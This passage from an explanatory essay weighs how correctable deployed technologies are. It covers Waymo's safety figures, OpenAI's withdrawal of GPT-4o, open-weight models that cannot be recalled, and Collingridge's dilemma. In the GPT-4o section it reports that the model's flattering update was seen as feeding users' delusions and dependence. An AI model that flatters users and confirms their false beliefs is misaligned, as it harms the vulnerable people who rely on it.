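
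These findings are consistent with the failed fixes. An injury count includes only faults that injure people, and passing a school bus or driving through a closed lane usually injures nobody. Even if the school-bus fault had injured five children, Waymo's total would have risen only from about 180 to about 185, and the headline figure would still have been 82%. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a company has repaired any particular fault. The figures also exclude freeways, because the human benchmark covers only surface streets, so they don't show whether California was right.

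They do affect how a regulator should respond elsewhere. If these cars are that much safer on city streets, suspending the whole service over the school bus failures would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented. Restricting the cars where they had failed, as both Waymo and California did on freeways, gave up much less of that safety benefit.

Companies must report crashes but not mileage, which only Waymo publishes. The institute's president warned that the federal data were not good enough for continuous monitoring if the cars spread widely in the next few years.

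### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

A chatbot's users may object when a company wants to replace the model, whereas Waymo's passengers did not campaign to be driven through construction zones.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. The company wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a single system, not to recall an unsafe one, although it also presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic. For anyone who thought GPT-4o was feeding delusions and dependence, the removal would have worked as a fix. But many users were furious. Some had built their writing or work around the old model, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

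In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which at ChatGPT's size is several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but this time the company went ahead. Subscribers could still use GPT-4o for six months after its first removal, and for more than nine months after OpenAI withdrew the model's flattering update in April 2025.

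The delay's harm is hard to estimate because nobody has established how many people GPT-4o made ill. Keeping the model also had benefits, and many of those who complained were presumably using it without trouble. But the protest was a poor measure of whether the benefits outweighed the harm. People who valued the model had good reason to speak up, and anyone whose false beliefs it was confirming would probably have sided with them. People who had been harmed and had stopped using it had little reason to campaign.

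OpenAI gave no warning before its first attempt, in August, and the replacement struck many people as cold. Before the second, in February, it spent months making the newer models warmer and gave two weeks' notice. A company may need to withdraw a model gradually, as doctors often do with a drug a patient depends on. That would add to correction time even when the company knows exactly what to do.

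### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could at least decide when to retire GPT-4o. A developer gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer doesn't know who has copies, receives no telemetry from them and can't switch them off.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. If 10,000 organizations run the faulty model and 5% of those still using it switch each month, about 5,400 will still have it after a year. Hospitals were similarly slow to replace Epic's first sepsis model, even though Epic knew its customers and could contact them. People also train open-weight models further for their own purposes, shrink them to fit on a laptop or build them into other products, and each of these versions can keep the fault under a new name.

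In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They urged websites to stop distributing models trained on it unless someone had made them safe. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the main site for sharing models. Users had already saved the file, and a replacement copy soon appeared on the same site.

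Openness helps with the earlier steps. A published model never changes without notice, so anyone can reproduce a fault years later, whereas a company may have already altered a closed model by the time outsiders complain. Outsiders can also look for the cause of a fault in an open model themselves, which Stella Laurenzo could not do with Claude Code, and they can repair their own copies without waiting for the developer. Users of an open model may therefore get a quicker diagnosis, but a fix may reach only those who look for it.

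### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a broader version of this problem in 1980, which the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and companies depend on the technology and resist any change.

Easy rollback seems to offer a way out of the problem Collingridge described. He was thinking of cars and nuclear power stations, which take decades to replace, while a chatbot company can change its product overnight, even after a billion people have started using it. He would probably have approved, since he advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct because mistakes are inevitable.

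But the cost of replacing equipment was only part of his point. The law review article describes the obstacle as groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is, and GPT-4o had such a group within 15 months of its launch. Rolling back to an earlier version also does nothing about a harm that every version shares, such as the loss of a skill that people no longer practise. To undo that, a company would have to withdraw the tool, which gets harder every year.

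Rollback leaves the knowledge half of the dilemma unsolved, because it is useful only after someone has noticed the harm. For slow harms, that may be years later, when the earlier version is obsolete. Uncertainty in the meantime doesn't necessarily make people cautious. The article describes an argument by Donald Ludwig and two colleagues about fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish it is safe to catch. They argued that political pressure raises the estimate because there is money in fishing more. A company deciding whether an ambiguous signal justifies withdrawing a popular model is under similar pressure.

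According to the article, rich countries have brought many technological risks under control since the 1970s, often after letting the problem grow. They did best when the harm arose in a familiar way, even if the technology was new. Driverless cars fit that description, since police, insurers and regulators were counting crashes long before Waymo existed. Control is likely to be harder, according to the article, when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology or when its capabilities are broad and hard to define, both of which are true of chatbots.

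It adds that letting a problem grow and then catching up counts as success only if nothing irreversible happens in between. Rollback has the same limit. Restoring last month's version of a chatbot can stop the bad answers, but it can't make up the time lost to a missed cancer diagnosis.
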